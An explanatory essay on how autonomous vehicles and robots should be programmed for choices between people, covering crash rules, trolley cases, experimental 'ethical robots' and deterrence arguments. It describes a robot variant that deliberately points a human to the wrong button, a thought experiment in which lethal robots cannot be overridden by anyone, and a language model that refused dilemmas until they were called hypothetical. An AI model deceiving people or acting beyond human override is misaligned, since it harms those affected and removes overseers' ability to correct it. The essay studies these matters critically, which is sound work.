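# How autonomous vehicles and other machines should be programmed for choices between people

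## What is decided when a machine is programmed for situations in which someone may be harmed?

An autonomous system is a machine that can alter its behaviour without direct human oversight or control. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but some medical robots and weapons are also autonomous. These machines sometimes act in situations where someone may be hurt, and how they act depends on choices their makers made beforehand. Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways, includes the question of which choices are permissible. Lawyers were the first to take up the case of cars. The earliest articles about it in philosophy journals date from 2014, according to Nyholm's *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018).

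A driverless car is going down a city street at 30 miles an hour when a man steps out from behind a parked van. The car can brake in its lane, and will probably still hit him, though more slowly. Or it can swerve as it brakes, towards an oncoming cyclist. A human driver would have a second or two to react, and whatever she did would be closer to a reflex than a decision. The car's response follows from software that engineers finished weeks or months earlier, without knowing that this man or this cyclist would be on the road.

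In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) thinks we can expect programmers and manufacturers to make a better decision than a startled driver, because they have time to think. A driver who panics, swerves and kills someone will probably not be prosecuted for that alone, since a split-second reaction involves no forethought or malice, but programmers and manufacturers cannot say they were taken by surprise.

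Two suggestions for avoiding this decision, handing control back to a human in an emergency and always braking, do not work. Lin cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to work out what was going on around them, and a driverless taxi has no driver to take over. Always braking may be a good policy, but choosing it is still a decision, and some people will do worse under it than under another policy. On a wet road, or with a lorry close behind, braking hard can be more dangerous than steering round the obstacle. "Always brake" is a crash rule, meaning any rule, explicit or implied by the software, for what a vehicle does when a collision is likely or unavoidable. Every car with automated steering and brakes has one. Nyholm adds that better engineering will not remove the question, since heavy, fast vehicles among unpredictable people cannot always stop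 in time. He considers the choice of program an ethical one when the car has several options that would each endanger different people.

### How a self-driving car selects a path

Waymo, which runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States, describes its system in four steps. Before the service opens in an area, the company maps the streets in detail, including kerbs and crosswalks, and the car later works out its position by matching sensor data to the map. As it drives, the car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which times the return of laser pulses to measure shape and distance), and software identifies pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other objects. It then predicts several paths that each of these might take. Finally, it plans a trajectory, which is the path the car will take and its speed along it. In the street described above, the sensors detect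 the man as he clears the van, the prediction software estimates where he and the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, and the planning software chooses a trajectory based on those estimates.

Lin, writing in 2016, expected programmers to write cost functions, which assign an expected cost to each option so that the car can choose the option with the lowest. Much of a car's behaviour is now learned in training rather than written as explicit rules about pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model trained in simulation with rewards and penalties for its actions. A second model, called the Critic, flags poor behaviour in records of real driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to train on, tests the retrained model in simulation, and releases it after a safety review. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from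 Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard system also checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory risks a collision.

So the engineers may never have considered a man, a van and a cyclist in that arrangement, but they have still influenced the outcome through the size of the penalties, the choice of simulated scenes and the limits in the checking system. Waymo does not give the penalties in either of its two posts. "Programming" has to include all three influences, or the term would leave out most of what determines how a modern car behaves.

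The machine's share of the driving varies from car to car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5, according to the roles of the human and the system. At Level 2, a person must supervise throughout. At Level 4, where Waymo operates, the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. The scale excludes automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car because it intervenes only for a moment, but it also follows a crash rule.

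### Dispositions

An engineer who programs a car to brake as sharply as possible whenever it would otherwise hit a pedestrian gives the car a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Francis and Karhu (2023) explain in *Getting machines to do your dirty work* that this is not the same as making the car brake for a pedestrian in advance, because the car might never meet the situation and never brake, or might meet it five times and brake five times. People have dispositions too, and can sometimes acquire them on purpose, for example by training themselves to keep their temper.

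When a person acquires a disposition, only that person changes, but a manufacturer installs the same disposition in every car it makes, so events that are rare for one car can become likely across the fleet. Francis and Karhu imagine a kind of collision that each car has a 0.01% chance of having. Somebody programming a single car could mostly ignore it. A company that expects to sell 100,000 cars could not, because the chance that none of them has such a collision is $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 0.0045%. In general, if each of $n$ cars independently has a chance $p$, the chance of at least one such collision is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the expected number is $np$, which here is ten.

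Real fleets are smaller than that, but growing. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027. With the same invented figure of 0.01%, the chance of at least one such collision would be about 33% for the present fleet and 86% for the planned one. Robotaxis also drive far more than private cars. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counts 14 cities with the service, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to report about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California alone in September. Waymo says it meets "one in a million" events every week. Most of those presumably hurt nobody, but the company should expect some situations that are too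 unusual for any one driver to plan for.

### Chances and outcomes, known and unknown people

The company can estimate how often a situation will arise, but it cannot know who will be in it. Philosophers use two pairs of terms to describe this ignorance.

An action can be judged ex ante, by each person's chances before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by who in fact gains and who loses. A vaccine that lowers everybody's risk of death is good for each person ex ante, but ex post it is bad for the rare patient who dies of a reaction to it.

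The other pair concerns the people themselves. An identified person is someone who the decision-maker knows, at the time of the decision, will suffer or escape the harm, such as a miner trapped behind a rockfall. A statistical person is someone whose identity nobody knows at that time, such as the miner whose life a stronger roof prop will save next year. Both are real people, and the statistical person may have just as much to lose.

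A person can be identified without being named. Once the car's sensors have detected the man by the van, a swerve would spare him, and anyone choosing for the car at that moment would be choosing about him in particular. When the engineers finished the software, he was a statistical person, one of the few hundred thousand people who might have walked out in front of one of their cars. His death can therefore be seen either as the unlucky result of a rule that was good for everybody or as something done to him. Much of the disagreement about programming machines is about which description should count.

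### Moral constraints and the trolley cases

Most people accept moral constraints, which are limits on harming one person even when the harm would produce more good overall. The choice is therefore less simple than it would be if only the total amount of harm mattered. In the usual example, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up declines to give up his organs. The surgeon may not kill him, even though his organs would save the five patients.

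In other cases most people do accept one death to prevent five, and the trolley problem is to explain the difference. It goes back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot, an English philosopher, imagined a runaway tram whose driver cannot stop it but can choose which of two tracks it takes. There are five workmen on the first track and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. We say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but most of us are appalled by the idea that the judge should have the innocent man executed.

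One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The driver does not need the workman to die and would be glad if he escaped, whereas the judge's plan fails unless his victim dies. Foot once found this explanation convincing but came to prefer one based on two kinds of duty. Negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to help others, and the duty to help is too weak to permit that.

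In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) described a case that she then thought this account got wrong. The driver has fainted, and you are a passer-by standing next to a switch. If you throw it, you kill the one workman, but if you leave it alone, you only let five people die. Foot's distinction implies that you should leave it alone, yet Thomson judged that you may throw it. In a second case, you are on a footbridge above the line, beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley if you push him off. Everyone she asked said that you may not push him, although pushing him would also kill one person and save five.

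Thomson doubted that the difference lies in using a person, as pushing the man does and throwing the switch does not. In her variant, the side track loops back towards the five, so the trolley will reach them unless the one man's body stops it. The bystander now needs the man just as the surgeon needs the donor, but she did not believe that an extra piece of track could make a major moral difference. Under her own proposal, you may make something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, provided that the means you use do not themselves violate that person's rights. Turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, but toppling a person off a bridge does. The proposal does not permit the surgeon to act, because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not redirect it at anyone. Thomson admitted that she could not see clearly why there should be an exception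 for redirecting threats, and its main attraction was that it fitted the verdicts.

In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs her argument, which adds a third option: you can also turn the trolley onto yourself. Morality does not require you to die for the five, so you may decline. But if you decline, you cannot make the workman die for them instead. When the third option is not available, Thomson argued, you cannot decently think yourself entitled to sacrifice him if you would not have sacrificed yourself. If you would have, he still has not consented, and you are free to do nothing. So the bystander may not throw the switch. Foot's idea that killing is worse than letting die then covers both the switch and the footbridge, and the trolley problem becomes "a nonproblem", in the words of a textbook summary from Oxford University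 Press.

Shaver is unconvinced. If you would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives, you have a serious defect, but you would still have to save the five if you could do it by blackening someone else's toenail. What a person would be willing to suffer reveals her character but does not settle which acts are permissible. This seems to be a good reply to the part of the argument about willingness. The part about consent does not need the third option, and accepting it means giving up a verdict that many people hold more firmly than any principle offered against it.

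Thomson's change of mind did not extend to the driver, who on her later view must turn towards the one, because he will kill somebody either way. This matters for cars because a car that stays in its lane and hits five people has run them over, which makes it more like the runaway tram than the passer-by at the switch. But each of these verdicts is about someone who can see the people on the tracks and who acts once, whereas an engineer decides how a fleet will be disposed to act towards strangers. Nyholm doubts that real crashes resemble trolley cases closely enough for the verdicts to be of much use. Even if they do, applying the verdicts to software requires a further premise. One such premise is what Francis and Karhu call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which they reject. It says that a machine may be programmed to do something if and only if an impartial human may do it when facing the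 same set of actions with the same morally relevant effects.

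## How have researchers tried to build machines that make moral choices?

The Reduction to Acts Thesis concerns what engineers may program a machine to do, not how they would do it. They could decide on the response themselves and program it in, or they could try to give the machine a way to work out which response is right.

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines by their degree of ethical ability. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent has general principles and can apply them to varied situations, including ones where the principles conflict. Moor's example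 is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose brains carry a law against harming people. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something), as normal adult humans do. Moor thought researchers should aim for explicit agents, because full ones may never exist and implicit ones are too limited.

Moor's line between implicit and explicit machines is hard to draw for a car. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, because that will maximise happiness and maximising happiness is right. They class this car as explicit and think someone could probably build a crude version now. If the engineers instead followed that reasoning themselves and programmed the car only to "steer towards fewer people", it would be implicit but would hit the same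 pedestrians. Moor classifies machines by how they work inside, so a machine can rank high and still choose badly.

### Rules given in advance

One way to build an explicit agent is to start from a moral theory or a list of duties, which machine ethicists call the top-down approach. The program takes a description of the situation, predicts the outcome of each available action, and returns the action the theory ranks highest. This approach best suits theories that judge actions by their consequences. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, the roboticist Alan Winfield points out that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, but it is much harder to see how to build one with an ethics of duty or virtue.

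*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres across. Robot A (for Asimov) had to reach a goal without entering a 60-centimetre square that represented a hole. Robot H, which stood in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Twice a second, A's software simulated about 30 possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated how dangerous each would be for A and for H.

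The paper illustrates the scoring with a danger scale from 0 to 10, on which falling into the hole scores 10 and a slow collision scores 4. If A stands still, it scores 0 and the human scores 10. If it drives into her path, they both score 4. A's rule was to protect itself when every action was equally safe for the human, and otherwise to take the action least dangerous for her. So it would collide with her to keep her out of the hole. In the real trials, A always avoided the hole when it was alone and always headed H off when H was there.

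The team then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that in 33 runs, A rescued one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (42%). A had enough time to rescue one, but it would start towards one robot, detect the danger to the other, turn towards that one instead, and reach neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The better runs depended heavily on chance, because small differences in the robots' starting positions and times sometimes led A's software to detect one danger clearly before the other.

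The rule had worked for one human because it only had to rank actions by the danger to her. With two, an action that is good for H may be bad for H2, and the program neither gave one of them priority nor made A stick to the choice it had made half a second earlier. Almost any tie-break, even a coin toss, would probably have saved more robots, as long as A stuck to the result. Winfield's group deliberately left one out because they wanted to see what happened in a balanced dilemma and thought that ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule.

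This was a very simple world. An overhead system tracked the position of everything for A, and a laptop ran the simulations. A also never had to injure one robot to save another, so the experiment did not test anything like the moral constraint against the surgeon taking the young man's organs.

Rules about what is forbidden bring a different difficulty because somebody has to interpret them. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) discusses the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for military robots. The governor blocks any proposed attack that breaks stored constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and checks the expected collateral damage against a table of acceptable levels. In simulations it limited the damage as intended. But the rules of engagement for Kosovo allowed soldiers to open fire on a person about to commit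 an act that endangers life, if there was no other way to prevent it. A program can apply that rule only if it can tell what the person intends.

Even a rule that works can be turned round. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a guessing game with two humanoid robots, one of which again stood in for a human. There were two buttons on the floor, and only the helper robot knew which was correct. As the "human" walked towards one of them, the helper predicted the outcome of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action $n$ it computed a value $q_{n,h}$ for the human and $q_{n,e}$ for itself, both of which rose with the final distance from the wrong button. It then took the action with the highest overall value $q_n$, and the experimenters changed only the line of code that defined this value:

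| Version | Overall value | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | $q_n = q_{n,h}$ | points out the correct button when the human heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q_n = q_{n,e}$ | goes to the correct button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | $q_n = -q_{n,h}$ | points to the wrong button when the human heads for the correct one |

Unsurprisingly, each version did what it was programmed to do. Little of the ethical robot's program was specifically ethical. Nearly all of it served to predict what people would do and work out how to influence them, and a swindler could use that just as well. Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring robots to check their rules with a secure server before operating, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that legislation should.

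### Learning from examples and rewards

In the bottom-up approach, designers supply examples labelled with moral verdicts, or rewards for good behaviour, instead of a moral theory. A learning algorithm then produces a program that extends the pattern to new situations. Formosa and Ryan compare this with the board game Go. Nobody could write down the rules for playing like an expert, but programs learned to do it, and something similar may be possible for morality.

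Sharkey describes an early attempt by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison. They asked members of the public to write stories about a trip to get medicine, and used the stories to work out which events could acceptably follow others. They then rewarded a simulated character for each step that fitted the stories and punished it for each step that did not. The character learned to get the medicine legitimately rather than steal it. Sharkey notes that people had chosen the scenario and set the rewards, and that the character had learned how to behave in a pharmacy. Riedl and Harrison hoped that a later system could read all the stories of a culture, and they assumed that the rest would outweigh the subversive ones. This assumption matters because a system that learns from examples has no other standard for identifying the bad ones.

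### Mixtures

Many designs combine given principles with learning. Arkin added a module to his governor that can tighten the constraints after an action turns out badly, but cannot loosen them. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist, started from a standard list of duties in medical ethics, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. The list doesn't settle what to do when the duties conflict, for example when a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help. So they gave their program, MedEthEx, a set of cases that people had already decided, and it searched for a logical rule that fitted the decisions. Under the rule it found, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. People can at least read and dispute this rule, but the designers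 had chosen the duties and the verdicts, and the program could not handle other kinds of cases. A related program ran on a small robot that decided whether to remind patients to take their medicine and when to report a refusal.

A more recent approach combines norms ranked by designers with a machine that learns how to satisfy them. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 simulated grid worlds modelled on trolley cases. A robot loses a point for each step it takes, gains 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 if it comes to harm. It may be able to pull levers or push people on its way. The software separately records which norms the robot has broken.

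In one of these worlds, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it throws a switch, and one dies if it pushes a bystander in front of the trolley. Suppose the designer ranks a ban on killing by pushing above a norm of minimising deaths. The robot gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and the higher norm has 200 times the weight of the lower one. Throwing the switch scores 1 on the ban and 0.4 on deaths, since three of a possible five people die, so its overall score is

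$$\frac{200 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.4}{201} \approx 0.997.$$

Pushing the bystander scores about 0.004. If the designer reverses the ranking of the two norms, pushing becomes the best action, at about 0.80, and throwing the switch drops to about 0.40. The score measures how well an action follows the designer's chosen ranking, and both rankings have defenders.

Machines can be hard to train to obey even a clear ranking of norms. Rosen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn more reward, and reported results for 14 combinations of a type of world and a ranking. In 12 of them, robots that learned from the task reward alone scored worse than robots acting at random, presumably because the quickest way to the goal usually involves ignoring the trolley. In the classic switch case, with minimising harm to humans as the top norm, they scored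 0.04 and the random robots 0.30. Subtracting a penalty for broken norms from the reward raised this to 0.94, and that method came first in all 14 combinations. Another method, which adjusts the penalty automatically to keep violations under a set limit, did worse than random in 13. A high score doesn't always show that training worked, since the random robots scored 0.955 in one combination.

### Language models

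Language models have learned from something close to the library that Riedl and Harrison had in mind, and they can discuss almost any dilemma, which the older systems could not. It is still unclear whether their answers follow a consistent set of principles.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to install such principles in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is old by now. They first simply instructed it to be self-interested or moral. Its choices in economic games changed, but they still did not respond sensibly to the payoffs. The team then fine-tuned two versions of the model, which means training it further on new examples. Each version got 400 worked examples from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the examples for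 the selfish version, the player maximised its own expected payoff. In those for the moral version, it maximised

$$(1-\kappa)\,U_{\text{own}} + \kappa\,U_{\text{same}},$$

where $U_{\text{own}}$ is the player's expected payoff given how others are likely to play, and $U_{\text{same}}$ is what it would get if the other player acted as it does. The second term is a version of Kant's idea that you should act only on principles that you could want everybody to follow. The team set $\kappa$ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

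These training examples did not involve cars. Lu and colleagues then gave both fine-tuned versions and the original model crash dilemmas from a 2016 survey of the public, running each study 200 times per model. The models often refused to answer until the researchers told them the scenarios were hypothetical. In the first dilemma, a car can kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. All three models answered every time that sacrificing the passenger was the moral choice, while between a fifth and a quarter of the people in the survey disagreed. Because the original model gave the same answer as the other two, this dilemma shows no effect of the fine-tuning.

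The moral and selfish versions gave different answers when asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The moral version's rating was about 66 out of 100 if travelling with a family member and 67 if with a coworker, while the selfish version's ratings were 20 and 87.5. Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish version's lower rating with family as what a self-interested buyer would show when more is at stake, but that seems doubtful. A selfish buyer with family on board should want the car that protects its passengers at all costs, yet the selfish version rated its likelihood of buying that car at zero. The average of 20 is also a little misleading. The reported spread is what would result if the model had answered 100 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest, which looks more like an unstable answer than a mild preference.

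Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples about a two-player game changed a model's answers about cars, but only partly in the way the theory predicts. The choice of model also matters. Without fine-tuning, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models almost never cooperated in most of the games in which GPT-4o nearly always did. These results also cover only answers to questions. Driving software that learns how to weigh people's safety has to produce trajectories, and a model's answers about which car to buy are weak evidence of how it would drive.

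### Should machines make moral judgements at all?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They define these as robots that reason morally without a human's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. Machine ethicists often say that such robots are inevitable because machines are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a life-or-death setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack, but leaves the decision to the operator.

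Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think ordinary safety engineering is the way to stop robots from hurting people. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody has proposed giving either of them moral reasoning. Calling a safe machine "moral" also encourages people to believe it cares about them. Another argument for moral machines is that complex robots will do things their makers cannot predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots operate. A Go program's next move is unpredictable, for example, but it can't hurt anyone. They want the development of commercial moral agents to stop until there are better reasons for building them.

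Formosa and Ryan accept that some machines, such as toasters, only need to be safe. They argue that safety is not enough when a machine could prevent harm by stepping in, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In these cases, they think a machine should make the judgement if a human would be too slow or could not do it at all, as with a car in an emergency. They reply to the objection that people disagree about ethics by saying that humans make hard choices despite disagreement.

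Formosa and Ryan are right that safety engineering has limits. A sensor on a lift door makes everyone safer, but a car that swerves away from a pedestrian and towards a cyclist moves the danger from one person to another, and someone has to decide when that is acceptable. Engineers can decide beforehand and build a car that carries out their decision, as with the car that steers towards fewer people, so the car itself need not decide. Their argument therefore gives a strong reason to make moral choices about cars, but a weaker reason to build cars that make moral choices. The weaker reason is strongest in situations the engineers did not foresee, where a machine with general principles might do better than one with fixed responses if it applied those principles reliably.

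The systems Sharkey reviewed could each handle only one narrow kind of situation, such as a hole in the floor, a patient refusing a pill or a simulated battlefield. She thinks Winfield's robot might belong in the same category as Moor's cash machine, because it cannot deal with varied situations or give reasons. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two groups, their own and the Andersons', that had put moral principles into physical robots. Sharkey also doubts that a machine without a living body could develop a sense of morality, because in mammals morality seems to have grown out of caring for offspring and kin. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying to make them competent.

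Keeping machines out of moral dilemmas is a reasonable policy for robot nannies and teachers, since people can do those jobs. It is harder to apply to cars, because they would have to stay off ordinary roads. We would also lose the chance to save lives with them, potentially thousands a year according to Formosa and Ryan.

If the cars do drive there, someone has to supply the moral verdicts, and none of these methods produces them. Winfield's group left the tie-break to ethicists, and the Andersons took their verdicts from cases that people had already decided. Rosen and colleagues let the designer rank the norms, and the 0.5 in the Kantian formula was simply a choice. Ethicists have many verdicts to offer, but most are about what a person may do. Some philosophers argue that a machine has no duties of its own. If they are right, engineers cannot assume that they should copy those verdicts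 into it.

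## May a machine be programmed to do what a person may not do?

Anyone who accepts the Reduction to Acts Thesis has to answer no. According to this thesis, we may program a machine to do something if and only if an impartial human may do it in the same choice situation. Two choice situations are the same if they offer the same set of actions with the same morally relevant effects. For example, a paramedic and a medical robot face the same choice situation if each can save the same patient from the same harm, although one would use her hands and the other a mechanical arm. The human has to be impartial because people are sometimes allowed to favour themselves or their children, and a machine has no interests or family of its own.

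The thesis would simplify engineers' work. To program a car for a collision, they would only have to ask how an impartial person should steer it, and philosophers have written a great deal about that. The thesis also fits what many people think. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarises research on how ordinary people judge life-and-death decisions, and reports that people apply the same norms to artificial agents as to human ones.

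### What a machine "ought" to do

The reasoning behind the thesis, as Francis and Karhu reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

1. We ought to program a machine to do what it ought to do.
2. What an agent ought to do depends on the morally relevant effects of the available actions.
3. If a machine and an impartial person face the same choice situation, their actions have the same morally relevant effects.
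4. So the machine ought to do whatever the person ought to do.
5. So we ought to program it to do whatever the person ought to do.

Step 3 is true by definition. Francis and Karhu mainly object to applying the word "ought" to machines. Present machines cannot be better or worse off, are not responsible for what they do, and cannot have or respond to moral duties. If "ought" means moral obligation, following step 1 would mean copying duties that do not exist.

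In a weaker sense, machines ought to do things. Thomson, in her book *Normativity* (2008), gives the example of a toaster, which ought to toast bread because one that didn't would be defective. But in this sense step 4 is false. An autonomous weapon ought to fire when an authorised soldier sends it a valid order, even if the target is an innocent civilian, whereas an impartial human operator ought not to direct it to fire. Francis and Karhu allow that "ought" may have other senses that suit machines, but they see no reason to expect any of them to match human obligation.

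Step 2 may be weak as well. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes Bob, who is driving to hospital with a snakebite that will kill him if he arrives late. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and he can only get past in time by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor, who is trapped. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, Bob may not push the boulder in the first version but may drive on in the second, although in both cases he would live and Victor would die. So either the "effects" in step 2 leave out something that matters, or they include who did the harm and how.

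If they include it, step 3 is in doubt, because an engineer who designs a car to hit someone has a different relation to the harm than a driver does. Woollard thinks we cannot assume that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing harm oneself. She thinks this depends partly on how we understand a car's behaviour, which kinds of car people develop, and what society expects of their makers and owners. We may have to settle some of this by agreement, since existing moral distinctions may not determine it.

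The thesis could be true even though the argument from the machine's duties fails. A defender could instead argue that an engineer who programs a car to run someone over is running that person over at a distance, like someone who sets a mantrap. This argument is better because the engineer does have duties. To answer it, Francis and Karhu need cases in which it is permissible to program an act but not to perform it.

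### Deterrence by known programming

Their first cases rely on an idea from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally. In one of Parfit's examples, a driver breaks down in a desert and promises a passing stranger a reward for taking him home. The driver is transparent, meaning that others can see his dispositions. If he always does what is best for himself, the stranger can see that he won't pay once he is safe, and leaves him there. He would do better if he were disposed to keep his promises even at a loss.

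Francis and Karhu apply the same reasoning to morality. They imagine a police department that replaces its hostage negotiators with robots programmed to respond to any hostage-taking with immediate lethal force, which will kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. The department announces the policy, so would-be kidnappers know that taking hostages would almost certainly get them killed, and in all likelihood nobody does it. It may well be permissible to program the robots like this, but it seems wrong for a human operator to order such an attack in an actual hostage situation, because by then the attack can no longer prevent the kidnapping.

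Their second case is an automatic device that will destroy the world if anyone launches nuclear weapons. Destroying the world is wrong even for a country under nuclear attack. But if rival states are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong, publicly programming the device makes nuclear war impossible. Francis and Karhu accept that there may be some moral objection to building the device, but think it is almost certainly permissible overall if it has this effect. They cite Bernard Williams, who argued in 1982 that threatening nuclear retaliation is less serious than carrying it out, at least if the threat is certain to work.

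Real threats are never certain to work. Suppose that human negotiators lose the hostages in 5% of kidnappings, an invented figure, while the robots lose them every time. If we count only hostages' deaths, and each kidnapping involves the same number of hostages, the robots have to deter more than 95% of kidnappings to save any lives. The test is much harder for the nuclear device. If an ordinary nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity, the device reduces expected deaths only if its chance of going off, for whatever reason, is less than a tenth of the chance of war without it.

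When deterrence fails, the police will want to switch the robots off. If kidnappers expect that, the threat loses its force. Francis and Karhu discuss a similar difficulty with another of their examples, since it seems irrational to program a machine to do something and then foreseeably stop it. One of their replies is to limit their claim to cases where nobody can override the program. There is no point in writing a program that we know we would override. The police must therefore lock themselves out of the hostage robots. But then nobody can intervene if a robot mistakes a family quarrel or a film set for a kidnapping, and the error will be fatal.

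A secret lethal program deters nobody. Its only effects are the deaths it causes, so there is no reason to treat it differently from the act. The police could instead announce that the robots will kill everyone but secretly program them to negotiate. As long as people believed the announcement, this would deter kidnappers just as well, and if a kidnapping happened anyway, the robots would kill nobody. So a lethal program is necessary only if outsiders can check it or the truth would leak out, which is why Parfit's condition of transparency matters. A company that publishes little about its software is not transparent in this sense, although people may learn how its machines behave by watching them.

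The thesis is supposed to hold in every case, so a single counterexample refutes it despite these limits. But the limits do make the counterexamples a poor guide to policy. Francis and Karhu mention in a footnote that the reverse is also possible, and that it can be wrong to program a machine to do something a person would be permitted to do. This lesson is probably more relevant to cars. A negotiator may be permitted to pay a ransom to save a child, but a machine that everyone knows will always pay gives people a reason to kidnap children. Similarly, people who learn that a car will always swerve for them may step into the road more often, and the swerve may endanger somebody else.

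A defender could narrow the thesis to cases where knowing about the program changes nobody's behaviour. Francis and Karhu admit that deterrence has no bearing on this version. Their own objection to it is that programmers do not know who the victims will be. An earlier objection relies on how rarely the situations occur.

### Rare situations

The philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves made that argument in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0*. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, they hold that robots are not really moral agents, so an ethics for robots should be consequentialist, judging actions purely by their results. They add that it may still be wrong for people, who are moral agents, to build such robots.

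As Francis and Karhu describe their chapter, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves suggest that our reason to provide a benefit shrinks in proportion to its probability, while the constraint against harming may weaken faster as the harm becomes less likely. It might then be wrong to kill one person to relieve any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. Similarly, it might be permissible to program a machine to kill in a situation that has only a 0.01% chance of arising, even though it would be wrong for anyone to kill once the situation arose.

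Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose a benefit has weight $B$ and the constraint against the killing that would produce it has weight $C = 100B$, so the killing is clearly wrong if both are certain. At probability $p$, the benefit counts for $pB$. Suppose the constraint counts for only $p^2C$. When $p = 0.0001$, the benefit counts for $0.0001B$ and the constraint for $0.000001B$, so the benefit outweighs the constraint by 100 to 1.

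Talbot, Jenkins and Purves thought that this would often justify ignoring constraints when programming cars, because cars will very rarely face situations where respecting people's rights conflicts with doing the most good. Francis and Karhu reply with their example of a fleet of 100,000 cars. Even if each car has only a 0.01% chance of meeting such a situation, the company is nearly certain to kill someone, and at that probability the constraint in the example regains almost its full strength. The company would miss this if it assessed the cars one at a time. It would add up 100,000 constraints, each with a weight of $0.00000001C$, and get $0.001C$, a thousandth of the weight of one killing, even though it should expect about ten killings.

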